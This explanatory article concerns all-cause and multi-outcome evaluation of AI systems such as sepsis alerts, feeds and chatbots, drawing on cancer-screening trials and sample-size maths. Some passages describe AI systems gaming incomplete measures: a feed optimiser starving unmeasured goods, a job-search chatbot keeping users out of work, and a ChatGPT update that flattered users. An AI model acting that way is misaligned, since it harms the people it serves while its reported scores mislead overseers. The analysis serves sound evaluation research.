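# All-cause outcome measures for evaluating AI systems that intervene in human lives

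## What an all-cause outcome measures

An all-cause outcome counts every event of one kind, such as death, injury or hospital admission, whatever its attributed cause. Medical researchers use these counts to test whether a treatment that prevents one disease leaves people better off overall. The same question arises for AI systems that act on people's lives, such as hospital alerts, suicide-risk models, social media feeds and chatbots. Developers and buyers usually judge these systems by the one result they want to improve.

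### The Minnesota screening trial

Cancer screening shows how far the two ways of judging can differ. From 1976, researchers in Minnesota tested people for hidden blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. They had divided 46,551 people aged 50 to 80 at random into three groups, offering one a yearly test, another a test every two years and the last only its usual care. Shaukat, Mongin and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term mortality after screening for colorectal cancer*, followed these people through death records for 30 years, by which time 33,020 of them had died. Deaths from bowel cancer were 32% lower with the yearly test than with usual care. Deaths from all causes did not fall. Prasad (2016), in *Cancer screening has never been shown to “save lives”*, gave the figures per 10,000 people, from which the deaths from other causes follow by subtraction:

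| Deaths per 10,000 people | Yearly test | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 128 | 192 |
| All other causes | 6,983 | 6,917 |
| All causes | 7,111 | 7,109 |

Three explanations fit these figures. First, the benefit may be real but too small to see in total deaths, a problem called dilution. If the test saved 64 people in every 10,000 and harmed nobody, total deaths would fall by less than 1%, and chance alone can move a total of this size by that much. Prasad calculated that the trial would have needed about five times as many people to detect such a fall reliably.

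Doctors may also have assigned some deaths to the wrong cause. If they mistakenly recorded bowel-cancer deaths as "heart failure" more often among screened patients, the bowel-cancer count in that group would fall even though nobody lived longer.

Or the screening programme may have caused other deaths. A false alarm can lead to an invasive procedure with fatal complications. Screening also finds slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the patient, who may then die from the treatment. The diagnosis itself carries a risk. Prasad cites evidence that men are more likely to have a heart attack or kill themselves in the year after learning they have prostate cancer.

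Lei, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, looked for such extra deaths in 17 screening trials with 1.3 million participants. Deaths from causes other than the target cancer were 0.2% higher with screening, and the data were compatible with anything from a 0.5% fall to a 0.9% rise. They concluded that screening must be saving lives where it reduces deaths from its target cancer. This inference is strong for lung cancer, which caused about a quarter of all deaths in the unscreened groups of the lung trials. Cutting lung cancer deaths by 20% would therefore lower total deaths by about 5%. The inference is weaker for bowel cancer, where the same 20% cut would lower total deaths by only 0.7% and a 0.9% rise in other deaths would cancel it. The most likely explanation of the Minnesota result is still that the benefit was too small to detect,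 but the pooled trials do not rule out a real harm that offset it.

### Targets, off-target effects and net results

The target measure of an intervention is the single result that its makers or buyers want to improve, which in Minnesota was deaths from bowel cancer. Any effect on something else, good or bad, is an off-target effect. The US National Lung Screening Trial, which compared two kinds of chest scan in 53,454 heavy smokers, may have found a good off-target effect. The group given the more detailed scan had 87 fewer deaths from lung cancer and 123 fewer deaths in total. The difference of 36 could be an unplanned benefit, but Prasad suspects chance, because deaths from heart disease and other cancers did not seem to fall.

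A countervailing harm is an off-target harm that offsets some or all of the intended benefit. Sasieni and Wald give the example of early radiotherapy for breast cancer in *Should a reduction in all-cause mortality be the goal*. It made the cancer less likely to return near its original site, but the radiation also reached the heart, and the extra cardiac deaths left no overall gain in survival. Doctors later found ways to spare the heart, which kept the benefit and removed most of the harm.

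An all-cause outcome measures the net result of benefits and harms. It would have revealed the harm from early radiotherapy, which a count of cancer deaths alone would have missed. But it would not have shown what caused the harm, and anyone who looked only at the total might have abandoned a treatment that needed fixing. Sasieni and Wald therefore call all-cause mortality "too crude a measure" to serve as the goal, and want researchers to estimate benefits and harms separately before adding them up. They object to relying on the total alone. A study can report both the total and its parts, and use the total to check whether the listed parts account for everything.

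### Why death is the model case

Death suits this kind of counting better than any other event because observers rarely disagree about whether it has happened and don't need to agree on the cause. Penston (2011) argued in *Should we use total mortality rather than cancer specific mortality* that the accuracy of the total depends only on finding the deaths.

Deaths from any cause are easy to count in countries with good records. The US national file of death certificates is considered complete, according to the National Academies' *High and Rising Mortality Rates Among Working-Age Adults* (2021), although errors in the recorded causes are common. Worldwide, about 61 million people died in 2023, but only about 12 million of those deaths have a usable record of the cause, according to the World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026*. Many poorer countries also fail to register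 some deaths, so researchers there have to follow participants individually to find out who has died.

The total also captures harm from causes that nobody thought to track. Governments reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19 between 2020 and 2023, but WHO estimates that 22.1 million more people died in those years than earlier trends predicted. That figure includes deaths from untested infections and from disrupted health care. Similarly, some cancer drugs have acted against tumours but killed more patients through toxicity than they saved. The US Food and Drug Administration cites such cases in its draft guidance for drug companies, *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025). The agency treats survival as a measure of both benefit and safety, and asks companies to assess it in every randomised cancer trial, even when the trial's main outcome is something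 else.

### From deaths to an outcome portfolio

An AI system intervenes in people's lives when its output changes what happens to people a researcher could identify and follow. It may do this through a professional, such as a nurse who responds to an alert or a social worker who responds to a risk score, or directly, by choosing what people see or by talking with them. A model that predicts protein shapes does not intervene in this sense. It may eventually change many lives, but only through a long chain of later decisions, and a researcher would have no particular people to follow.

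The people an AI system affects are often not its users. For example, a patient doesn't see the alert that brings the nurse. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates harm to the user from harm to others, and gives the example of an employer who rejects a job applicant because they trust a model's biased judgement.

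Few of these effects are fatal, so a count of deaths would miss most of them. Researchers can instead use an outcome portfolio, a set of outcomes from several parts of life that they fix in advance and report together. Three common systems illustrate what it would need to include.

| System | Usual target measure | Some outcomes it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Accuracy in flagging patients who get worse, or time until they receive antibiotics | Deaths from any cause; side effects of unneeded antibiotics; transfers to intensive care; length of stay; care of patients who set off no alert |
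| Social media feed | Time in the app, clicks and return visits | Sleep; mood; time with friends; knowledge of the news; hostility towards political opponents |
| Chatbot | Users' ratings of its answers, or how many users come back | Loneliness; dependence on the chatbot; skill at the same tasks without help; accuracy of beliefs; delay in seeking professional help |

The hospital alert is closest to the screening trial. Sepsis kills many of the patients who get it, so researchers can still count every death on the ward and add the other outcomes to that count. They need to include patients who set off no alert, because a nurse who answers a false alarm leaves another patient to do so.

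A count of deaths is close to useless for evaluating an app's feed. A six-week study of five thousand people in their twenties would probably record one death or none, whatever effect the feed had on them. A feed affects people largely through their time and attention. An extra hour in the app replaces an hour of something else, and the effect depends a good deal on whether that was television or sleep.

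A chatbot's effects can take months to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes a safety test, yet the student comes to depend on the companion and makes decisions differently. To detect such effects, they propose measuring changes in users' beliefs and feelings, changes in what users do during and after the conversations, and the quality of what the user and system produce together.

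A count of all deaths includes those that happened in ways nobody anticipated, while a portfolio of outcomes includes only what somebody thought to measure. A portfolio also has no natural total, because a point of mood and an hour of sleep can't be added together as two deaths can. All-cause counts of non-fatal events, such as all emergency visits or all days off work, keep some of the advantage of counting deaths because they also require no judgement about cause. But they are less complete than death records. For example, a count of emergency visits misses an injured person who stays at home.

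### Output tests and outcomes in people

Developers mostly test AI systems by giving them prompts or past cases and scoring the output. A good score cannot show what happens to people, because that depends on what they do with the output. Clinicians may ignore a correct alert. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that a chatbot writes working code that its users misunderstand and misapply. A bad score does not establish harm either. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, finding manipulative language in a reply does not establish that it changed anyone's decision.

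Few evaluations have looked at the user. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical performance from 257 computing papers, most of them from 2017 to 2023. They found that 57.3% of the measures assessed the model itself, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between user and output (some measures fell into more than one category). Weidinger and colleagues cite a stricter count for generative AI, which found that fewer than 6% of evaluations up to December 2023 considered human interaction. Both counts end around the time chatbots came into wide use, so they describe the field's early practice better than its current practice.

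Output tests are still important because they are fast and expose no one to harm, and a system that fails one may not be worth trying on people. Ibrahim and colleagues add that once an experiment with people has tied a pattern in a model's replies to a real effect, developers can quickly screen for that pattern. The test then works as a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Its value depends on that experiment and on whether later models and users resemble the ones in it.

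### How a trial measures an effect

The most dependable way to learn what a system does to people is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people either to receive the intervention or to join a control group, which goes without it or continues as usual. In a large trial, the two groups will be alike in age, health and everything else, even things nobody measured, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the intervention. Before the trial starts, the researchers name the primary outcome that will decide its main result, so that they can't measure twenty outcomes and then choose the most favourable.

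*European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and Mansson, 2025) reports a trial of 162,236 men in eight countries, about half of whom were invited to repeated blood tests. The primary outcome was death from prostate cancer. After 23 years, the risk of such a death was 13% lower in the invited group. This is the relative reduction, measured as a share of the uninvited group's risk. The absolute reduction, which is the difference between the two groups' risks, was 0.22 percentage points, or one prostate cancer death prevented for every 456 men invited. Both figures are correct, but only the absolute one shows that screening helped few of the men invited, because death from prostate cancer was rare.

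Every such estimate comes with a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the absolute reduction, the 95% interval ran from 0.10 to 0.34 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. An interval that includes zero does not prove that there is no effect. *Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test for prostate cancer screening* (Franco, Hwang and Jung, 2026) pooled four trials and estimated 5 fewer deaths from all causes per 1,000 men, with an interval from 15 fewer to none. The central figure is more than twice its estimate of 2 prostate-cancer deaths prevented per 1,000, which suggests that even data on 675,121 men give only a rough estimate of the change in total deaths.

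An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups in a trial as they were randomized, so it includes people who were offered the intervention but never used it. A per-protocol analysis estimates the effect of following the plan. Kaminski, Kalager and colleagues (2026) report both in *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality*. Over 13 years, people invited to a colonoscopy had 19% fewer colorectal cancers than people who were not invited. In the per-protocol analysis, the reduction was 45%. The larger figure is more relevant to a person deciding whether to attend. It is also less reliable, because people who attend may differ in health and habits from those who do not, and the analysts have to adjust for differences they can only partly observe. For a hospital deciding whether to install an alert, the intention-to-treat figure is usually the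 relevant one, since it includes the alerts that staff will ignore.

Mood, loneliness and knowledge have no natural unit like a death, so researchers often report effects on them in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If people rate their mood from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation is 2 points, an intervention that raises the average by 0.2 points has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 54% of it. Researchers can use this common scale to compare the sizes of effects on sleep and mood, but not to decide which matters more.

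## Why success on one measure can hide a worse overall result

An AI system can improve its target measure and still leave people worse off. It may harm them in ways the measure doesn't record. Its developers may pursue the measure so hard that they take time or effort from something people needed more. A predictive system can also help cause the bad outcomes it predicts, which makes it look accurate.

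### The surrogate paradox

Researchers use a surrogate when the outcome they care about is slow or expensive to measure. They usually check first that the surrogate predicts that outcome, but one that passes this check can still mislead. Suppose a good result on a blood test lowers a patient's risk of death, and a new drug raises the share of patients with a good result from 50% to 70%. The drug also damages the heart, which adds 1.5 percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

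| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good test result | 50% | 70% |
| Risk of death with a good result | 7% | 8.5% |
| Risk of death with a bad result | 12% | 13.5% |
| Risk of death overall | 9.5% | 10% |

The drug gives an extra 20% of patients a good blood test result, and each one's risk of death falls by 5 percentage points. This lowers the overall risk by 1 point, but the drug's damage to the heart raises it by 1.5 points, for a net increase of 5 deaths per 1,000 patients. The blood test does not reveal this increase, because patients with a good result do better than patients with a bad one whether or not they take the drug.

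A treatment can make an outcome worse even when it improves a surrogate measure and a better surrogate improves the outcome. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even when the surrogate meets the formal criteria statisticians had proposed. Some heart-rhythm drugs, for example, suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised deaths. A sepsis alert could fail in a similar way if patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner but false alarms kept nurses from other patients.

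In 2013 the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions to ask about a surrogate, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises:

- Could the treatment harm people by a path that bypasses the surrogate, as the heart damage does?
- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Pupils who open a learning app every day may learn more because they are keen. Reminders that bring other pupils back every day might then teach them little.
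- Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? Suppose an app adds half an hour of sleep for 80 people who already sleep enough and takes an hour from 20 who don't. Average sleep rises by 12 minutes, but the only people whose health changes get worse.

If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", there is more reason to trust the surrogate. The answers are still judgements, and data on the surrogate alone cannot show whether they are right.

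Developers who compare versions of a system also need to know whether the harm grows with the benefit. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains why this matters for cancer drugs. If a drug's toxicity is unrelated to its effect on the surrogate, a larger improvement in the surrogate can still predict longer survival. If toxicity rises with that effect, a larger improvement may not lengthen survival. Setting a sepsis alert to fire more often probably resembles the second situation, since it catches more cases but also interrupts staff more.

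The discussion so far concerns averages, which can hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a treatment that helps prevent strokes in every patient. This effect alone would lengthen every patient's life, but the treatment also kills some patients through another effect. If it saved more people than it killed, even a count of all deaths would look favourable.

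### Optimising an incomplete measure

The drug in the example above did harm through a side effect. When resources are limited, an intervention can cause a loss even without a side effect, because resources used to improve the measured result are no longer available for other things.

Suppose a team has 10 units of effort to divide between two goods, and the value of each good is the square root of the effort spent on it. Each extra unit of effort on a good adds less value than the one before. The team's managers measure only the first good.

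| Effort on the measured good | Effort on the other good | Value of the measured good | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the managers are right to ask for more of the measured good, because the total rises with it. Past an even split of effort, the total falls but the measure keeps rising. The last unit of effort adds 0.16 to the measured good and reduces the other good by 1.00. Someone who saw only the measure would see steady improvement down the table.

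*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a general version of this problem. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. An AI system is given a measure that depends on only J of them (J < L). It keeps improving this measure step by step, indefinitely, with limited resources. The system takes resources from the other attributes because their loss does not lower its score.

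They proved that the person eventually ends up worse off, by an arbitrarily large amount, under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, let U(s) be the value of a state s to the person, and let C(s) ≤ 0 for the states that resources allow. For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact (here, closed and bounded). The second condition is that at least one unmeasured attribute can fall low enough for its loss to outweigh the gains.

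When the first condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value it adds per unit of resource it uses. If attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, and raising any of them always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, then the condition holds when every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. In that case, the result applies to every measure that omits some attributes and rises with the ones it includes.

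Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed whose designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space limit the sum of the squares of the four attributes to 100, so the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the system maximises only revenue plus engagement quality, and the other two cannot fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each measured attribute and none of the others, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, which began with plenty of variety and well-being, the total rose for a while, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The same happened with every pair of attributes they put in the measure.

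Harm is not guaranteed when the conditions fail. If returns did not diminish, and the value of each good in the table equaled the units of effort spent on it, every split would be worth 10 and pursuing only one good would not reduce the total. If an unmeasured attribute cannot fall far, the loss is limited, as in the table. And if the system cannot affect the unmeasured attributes, every gain in a suitably chosen measure is a real gain.

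Designers can also change the measure while the system runs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps will increase total value if the system wastes nothing and the measure covers the attributes to which total value is most sensitive at that moment. In the table, the system would pursue the measured good up to the even split and then stop. If the system may be wasteful, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

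Companies revise their measures, so the theorem does not predict that every feed will end up harming its users. It does mean that designers need information from outside the measure to know when to stop optimizing for it. For example, users' ratings of a chatbot can keep rising as it becomes more flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much.

### Predictions that make themselves true

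Hospitals use predictive models to decide who gets a treatment, and usually judge these models by accuracy. One common score is the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The hospital decides to keep it for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. With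 invented survival figures for 100 patients of each type, the result could look like this:

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Six-month survivors, all patients | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

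The new policy causes 20 additional deaths within six months, yet the model's score improves. This happens because the model already ranked patients with fast-growing tumours lower, and withholding treatment from them widens the gap between the groups.

A model can also look less accurate because it helped patients. Suppose a model labels 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk, and without treatment 20 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would have a heart attack. Doctors give the high-risk group a preventive drug, which cuts its heart attacks to 10. The model's AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.50, so a hospital that judged the model by AUC might switch it off even though it had helped prevent a third of the heart attacks.

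van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC means harm and when it means benefit. They assumed that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The answer depends on the earlier policy. In the radiotherapy example, a rise means harm because only the patients with poor prospects had their treatment changed. If doctors had treated no one before, and now treated only patients with good prospects, the same rise would mean that those patients had benefited.

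Calibration, another common test, checks whether predicted risks match observed rates. In the radiotherapy example, calibration would change because the model predicted 40% survival for the fast-growing group and only 20% survived. But calibration would also change after the successful heart-attack programme. Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that stays calibrated after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Doctors either treated the same people as before or changed treatment only where it had no effect.

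These results come from proofs and simulations in a simple setting that leaves out much of real hospital practice. In the simulations, harmful models gained accuracy even without extreme treatment effects, and their AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. How often this happens in hospitals is unknown, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened to untreated patients if they had been treated.

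A study of doctors' own predictions gives some idea of the possible scale. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after their hearts had stopped and restarted. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest in cases where doctors might have limited treatment. Specialists reviewed each death and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive with continued support. In 64% of cases at least one reviewer put this chance at 1% or more, and in 16% all of them did. In 14%, at least one reviewer put it at 10% or more.

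Most of these patients would probably have died anyway, though the reviewers knew that each patient had died, which may have lowered their estimates of survival. Still, the study suggests that some deaths resulted from the prediction. A model trained on such records would learn that patients like these always die.

The error can also become harder to correct. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model used to decide which patients get a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose the model predicts that fewer than 10% of stem-cell transplant patients will survive, and the hospital refuses them the machine. Their survival may then get worse. If the machine later improves enough to save them, doctors will not find out, because none of these patients receive it.

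The same loop occurs outside medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a lender that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because a model predicts a default, and the extra cost then causes the default.

Researchers can avoid the problem with a randomised trial that measures patients' outcomes instead of accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers, so that only some of them have access to the model. They found that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI still focused on predictive performance. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* that the problem begins before deployment. They reviewed general-purpose medical models released since 2023 and found that only small ones built on electronic health records had been trained on data linking treatments to patients'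 outcomes. They compare this to the period before the 1990s, when drug trials relied too heavily on surrogate measures.

### How off-target effects arise

The theory explains why off-target effects can outweigh a gain, but not where to look for them. Most off-target effects that matter for AI systems arise in one of the following ways, and a single system can produce several at once.

- **Use of time.** A system can take time from something else, as a feed does, and its logs do not show what. It can also free time, for example when software saves a doctor an hour of paperwork and the doctor spends it with patients.
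- **Displacement.** A harm or activity may move to another place, product or person instead of disappearing. If a platform bans discussion of extreme dieting, some users may move to a forum with no moderators. The platform's own count of harmful posts would fall even if the total did not. Detecting this requires an outcome that covers all the places people might go, such as all hospital admissions for eating disorders.
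- **Changed behaviour by staff.** Nurses who expect an alert may check patients less often, and nurses who hear too many may stop responding. Doctors may also apply a model's prediction to decisions that its developers never tested. The model's output can remain the same while the care around it changes.
- **Lost skills.** A doctor who reads scans with an AI system may become worse at reading them alone. Performance with the system would not show this. It would appear only when the system was unavailable or wrong, so researchers have to test people without it.
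- **Effects on people who are not users.** A navigation app can save drivers time by sending them down a quiet street, where the residents get the noise and the danger. The drivers' ratings and journey times leave the residents out. Colleagues, relatives and people competing for the same job or hospital bed can also gain or lose from a system they never use.

### When a target measure is enough

Developers could reply that these examples only show the danger of a badly chosen target, and sometimes they would be right. For a machine that reads postcodes on envelopes, the share of letters sent to the wrong town is close to a complete measure, because the machine has few other ways to affect anyone. A target can also be enough when it covers most of what is at stake. In a trial of an emergency treatment for patients who would otherwise probably die within days, survival leaves out much less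 than click counts do for a feed.

Most systems that intervene in people's lives are hard to judge by one number, and even a measure closely tied to the goal can fail when developers optimize for it heavily. Suppose a measure equals the true goal plus some error. Developers who test thousands of versions and keep the one with the highest score are selecting partly for the goal and partly for the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from error, and pursuing even higher scores becomes useless or harmful.

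Optimisation is much safer when errors follow a bell curve, because extreme errors are then very rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, showed that if the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as developers demand higher scores. For example, if the goal and the error are unrelated and the goal has four times the variance, each extra point at the top of the measure adds about 0.8 points to the goal. They also constructed a case in which large errors go with poor results, and the goal falls towards zero as the score rises. A misleading headline that attracts millions of clicks may be an error of this kind. Developers seldom know which case they are in, because they can observe the measure but not the goal or the error separately.

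Including the true goal in the measure does not always solve the problem either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a measure can still fail if it also gives a little credit for a step towards the goal. For example, the developers of a job-search chatbot might award 100 points when a user gets a job and 5 points for each week of interview practice. If a user who gets a job stops practising and doesn't return for 100 weeks, that success earns about 1 point a week, while a user who keeps practising earns 5. A system that maximised the average weekly score would keep people practising and out of work, even though a job earns twenty times as many points as a week of practice.

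A single target is safest when the system has few other ways to affect people, the measure has no extreme errors, and developers optimise it only modestly. Developers cannot confirm the first two conditions from the target's figures alone, so they have to measure other outcomes at least once to find out whether they can safely ignore them.

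## How many people a study needs to detect a change in total outcomes

Detecting an effect on deaths from all causes usually requires a much larger study than detecting an effect on deaths from one cause, because deaths that the intervention cannot affect dilute its effect. For an outcome as rare as suicide, this dilution can raise the number of people needed from about a hundred thousand to more than a million.

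### How dilution works

Suppose 10% of the people in a study die, including 0.5% who die from the disease an AI system is meant to prevent. The system prevents a fifth of those deaths and affects no others. The risk of dying from the disease falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, and the risk of dying from any cause falls from 10% to 9.9%. Both risks fall by 0.1 percentage points.

The two counts differ in how much they vary by chance. With 70,000 people in each arm (one group with the system and one without), researchers could expect these results:

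| | Without the system | With the system | Difference | Typical chance variation in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the target disease | 350 | 280 | 70 | 25 |
| Deaths from all causes | 7,000 | 6,930 | 70 | 112 |

A difference of 70 deaths can be distinguished from chance when random variation typically changes it by 25, but not when random variation changes it by 112. Deaths from other causes increase this variation without increasing the expected difference.

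Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant effect (one whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero) if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, which requires a true difference about 2.8 times the typical chance variation. The number of people needed in each arm is then

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the system, and 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. In the example, n is about 70,000 for deaths from the disease and 1.4 million for all deaths.

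The ratio between these numbers has a simple form. Let p be the total risk, f the share of all events that come from the target cause, and r the proportion of target events that the system prevents. The difference in risk is rfp in both counts. If events are uncommon and r is small, the expression in square brackets is about 2fp for the target and 2p for the total, so

n for the target ≈ 15.7 / (r²fp)

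n for the total ≈ 15.7 / (r²f²p)

An all-cause study therefore needs about 1/f times as many people as a study of deaths from the disease alone, where f is the disease's share of all deaths. In the example, the disease causes a twentieth of all deaths, so the all-cause study has to be 20 times as large. For the Minnesota screening trial, which had about 15,500 people per arm, the full formula gives 79,000 per arm. This agrees with Prasad's estimate that the trial needed about five times as many people.

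Measuring all deaths instead of target deaths increases the required sample size even more when an intervention prevents most of the target deaths, because preventing them also removes much of the chance variation in their number. Sasieni and Wald imagine a treatment that prevents 70% of deaths from a disease that causes 5% of all deaths. If 3% of people die during the study, it needs 41,000 people in total for 90% power to detect the effect on deaths from the disease, and 1,095,000 to detect the effect on all deaths, 27 times as many.

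Brenner, Arribas and colleagues (2018), in *Outcome measures in clinical trials of treatments for acute severe haemorrhage*, state that a trial of a drug against bleeding needs four times as many patients if bleeding causes only half of the deaths. This is right when comparing two trials that both count all deaths and have the same total risk, if the drug can affect every death in one and half the deaths in the other. Within a single trial where bleeding causes half the deaths, switching from counting bleeding deaths to counting all deaths only doubles the number of patients needed, because there are fewer bleeding deaths to count.

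*Tranexamic acid for acute gastrointestinal bleeding (the HALT-IT trial)* (Brenner, Afolabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of a drug that slows the breakdown of blood clots, in patients with bleeding from the gut. The investigators had planned to compare all deaths among 8,000 patients. Once the trial was under way, they saw that many patients were dying of cancer, sepsis and other causes, which diluted any effect of the drug on total deaths. They enlarged the trial to 12,000 patients on the assumption that bleeding would cause 60% of deaths, but the share turned out to be about 40%. If 10% of untreated patients died and the drug prevented a quarter of bleeding deaths, 9% of treated patients would still die, and the enlarged trial would have had about 46% power to detect the difference. Before seeing results by group, the investigators changed the primary outcome to death from bleeding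 within five days, which gave them 85% power.

### Estimates for cancer screening and suicide prevention

In *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials*, Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues (2019) simulated 10 million people and scaled the results down to find the smallest screening trial whose expected result would be statistically significant.

| Screening for | People per arm, deaths from the cancer | People per arm, all deaths | Years of follow-up when a fall in all deaths is detectable |
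|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer (heavy smokers) | 2,000 | 40,000 | 11 to 13 |
| Breast cancer | 6,000 | More than 300,000 | 16 to 26 |
| Bowel cancer | 8,000 | 600,000 | 15 to 20 |

A trial of exactly this size would have about an even chance of a significant result. Raising its power to 80% would take about twice as many people.

The follow-up window is limited because screening needs time to prevent deaths, and the people it saves eventually die of something else. In the simulated lung trial, the screened group had 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 people after 15 years. After 45 years the difference was zero because everyone in both groups had died, but the screened group had lived 195 more years in total per 1,000 people. Over decades of follow-up, researchers can therefore learn more from how long people live than from how many have died.

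The numbers are similarly large for an AI system already in use. The US veterans' health service uses a model to find the patients at highest risk of suicide, so that clinicians can review their care. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, reported that 0.28% of these patients died by suicide within six months, 0.52% died from other external causes (such as accidents), and 2.23% died from any cause. If the programme cut suicides by a fifth and changed no other deaths, a randomised trial with 80% power would need these numbers:

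| Outcome | Six-month risk | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.28% | 126,000 |
| Death from any external cause, including suicide | 0.80% | 383,000 |
| Death from any cause | 2.23% | 1,080,000 |

The model identified 40,816 patients in 22 months. At that rate, a trial would take about 11 years to recruit enough people to detect the fall in suicides, and about 97 years to detect the same fall in total deaths.

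### When a harm offsets the benefit

These calculations assume that the system affects only the target cause. If it also adds an amount h to the risk of dying from something else, the fall in total risk becomes

d = rfp − h

In the first example, the benefit, rfp, is 0.1 percentage points. If the harm, h, is 0.05 points, half the benefit remains and an all-cause study needs four times as many people as it would with no harm, or 5.6 million per arm. If h is 0.1 points, the harm cancels the benefit, leaving no fall in total deaths for a study of any size to detect. A harm of this size would raise the death rate from other causes only from 9.5% to 9.6%.

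A harm is easier to detect when it raises deaths from one cause and researchers count those deaths separately. If all the extra deaths were from heart disease, and the risk of dying from it rose from 0.2% to 0.3%, about 39,000 people per arm would be enough. An FDA background document (2018) describes a trial of tolbutamide, a diabetes drug, in which patients who took the drug died from heart and circulatory disease at about two and a half times the rate of patients treated by diet alone. The investigators stopped using the drug because of this difference, but they might have continued if they had looked only at total deaths, which did not rise significantly.

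Counting each cause separately works less well when nobody knows which causes the system might affect. A harm spread thinly over many causes could be too small to detect in any one of them, and unrelated outcomes could also dilute it too much to detect in the total.

The balance between benefit and harm also depends on who is in the study. Sasieni and Wald describe an intervention that cuts deaths from one disease by 30% and doubles deaths from another. In a population that would otherwise have 100 deaths from the first disease and 30 from the second, it prevents 30 deaths and causes 30. In a population that would otherwise have 400 deaths from the first and 10 from the second, it prevents 120 and causes 10. An all-cause result from one population would be a poor predictor of the result in the other, even though the intervention has the same relative effect on each disease in both.

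### Reading a result of "no significant difference"

Suppose a trial with 10,000 people per arm records exactly 1,000 deaths in each. The best estimate is that the system made no difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 fewer to 8 more deaths per 1,000 people. If the system prevents one death per 1,000 from its target disease, the interval still includes an overall harm eight times as large as that benefit, so it would be wrong to report that the system "did not affect mortality".

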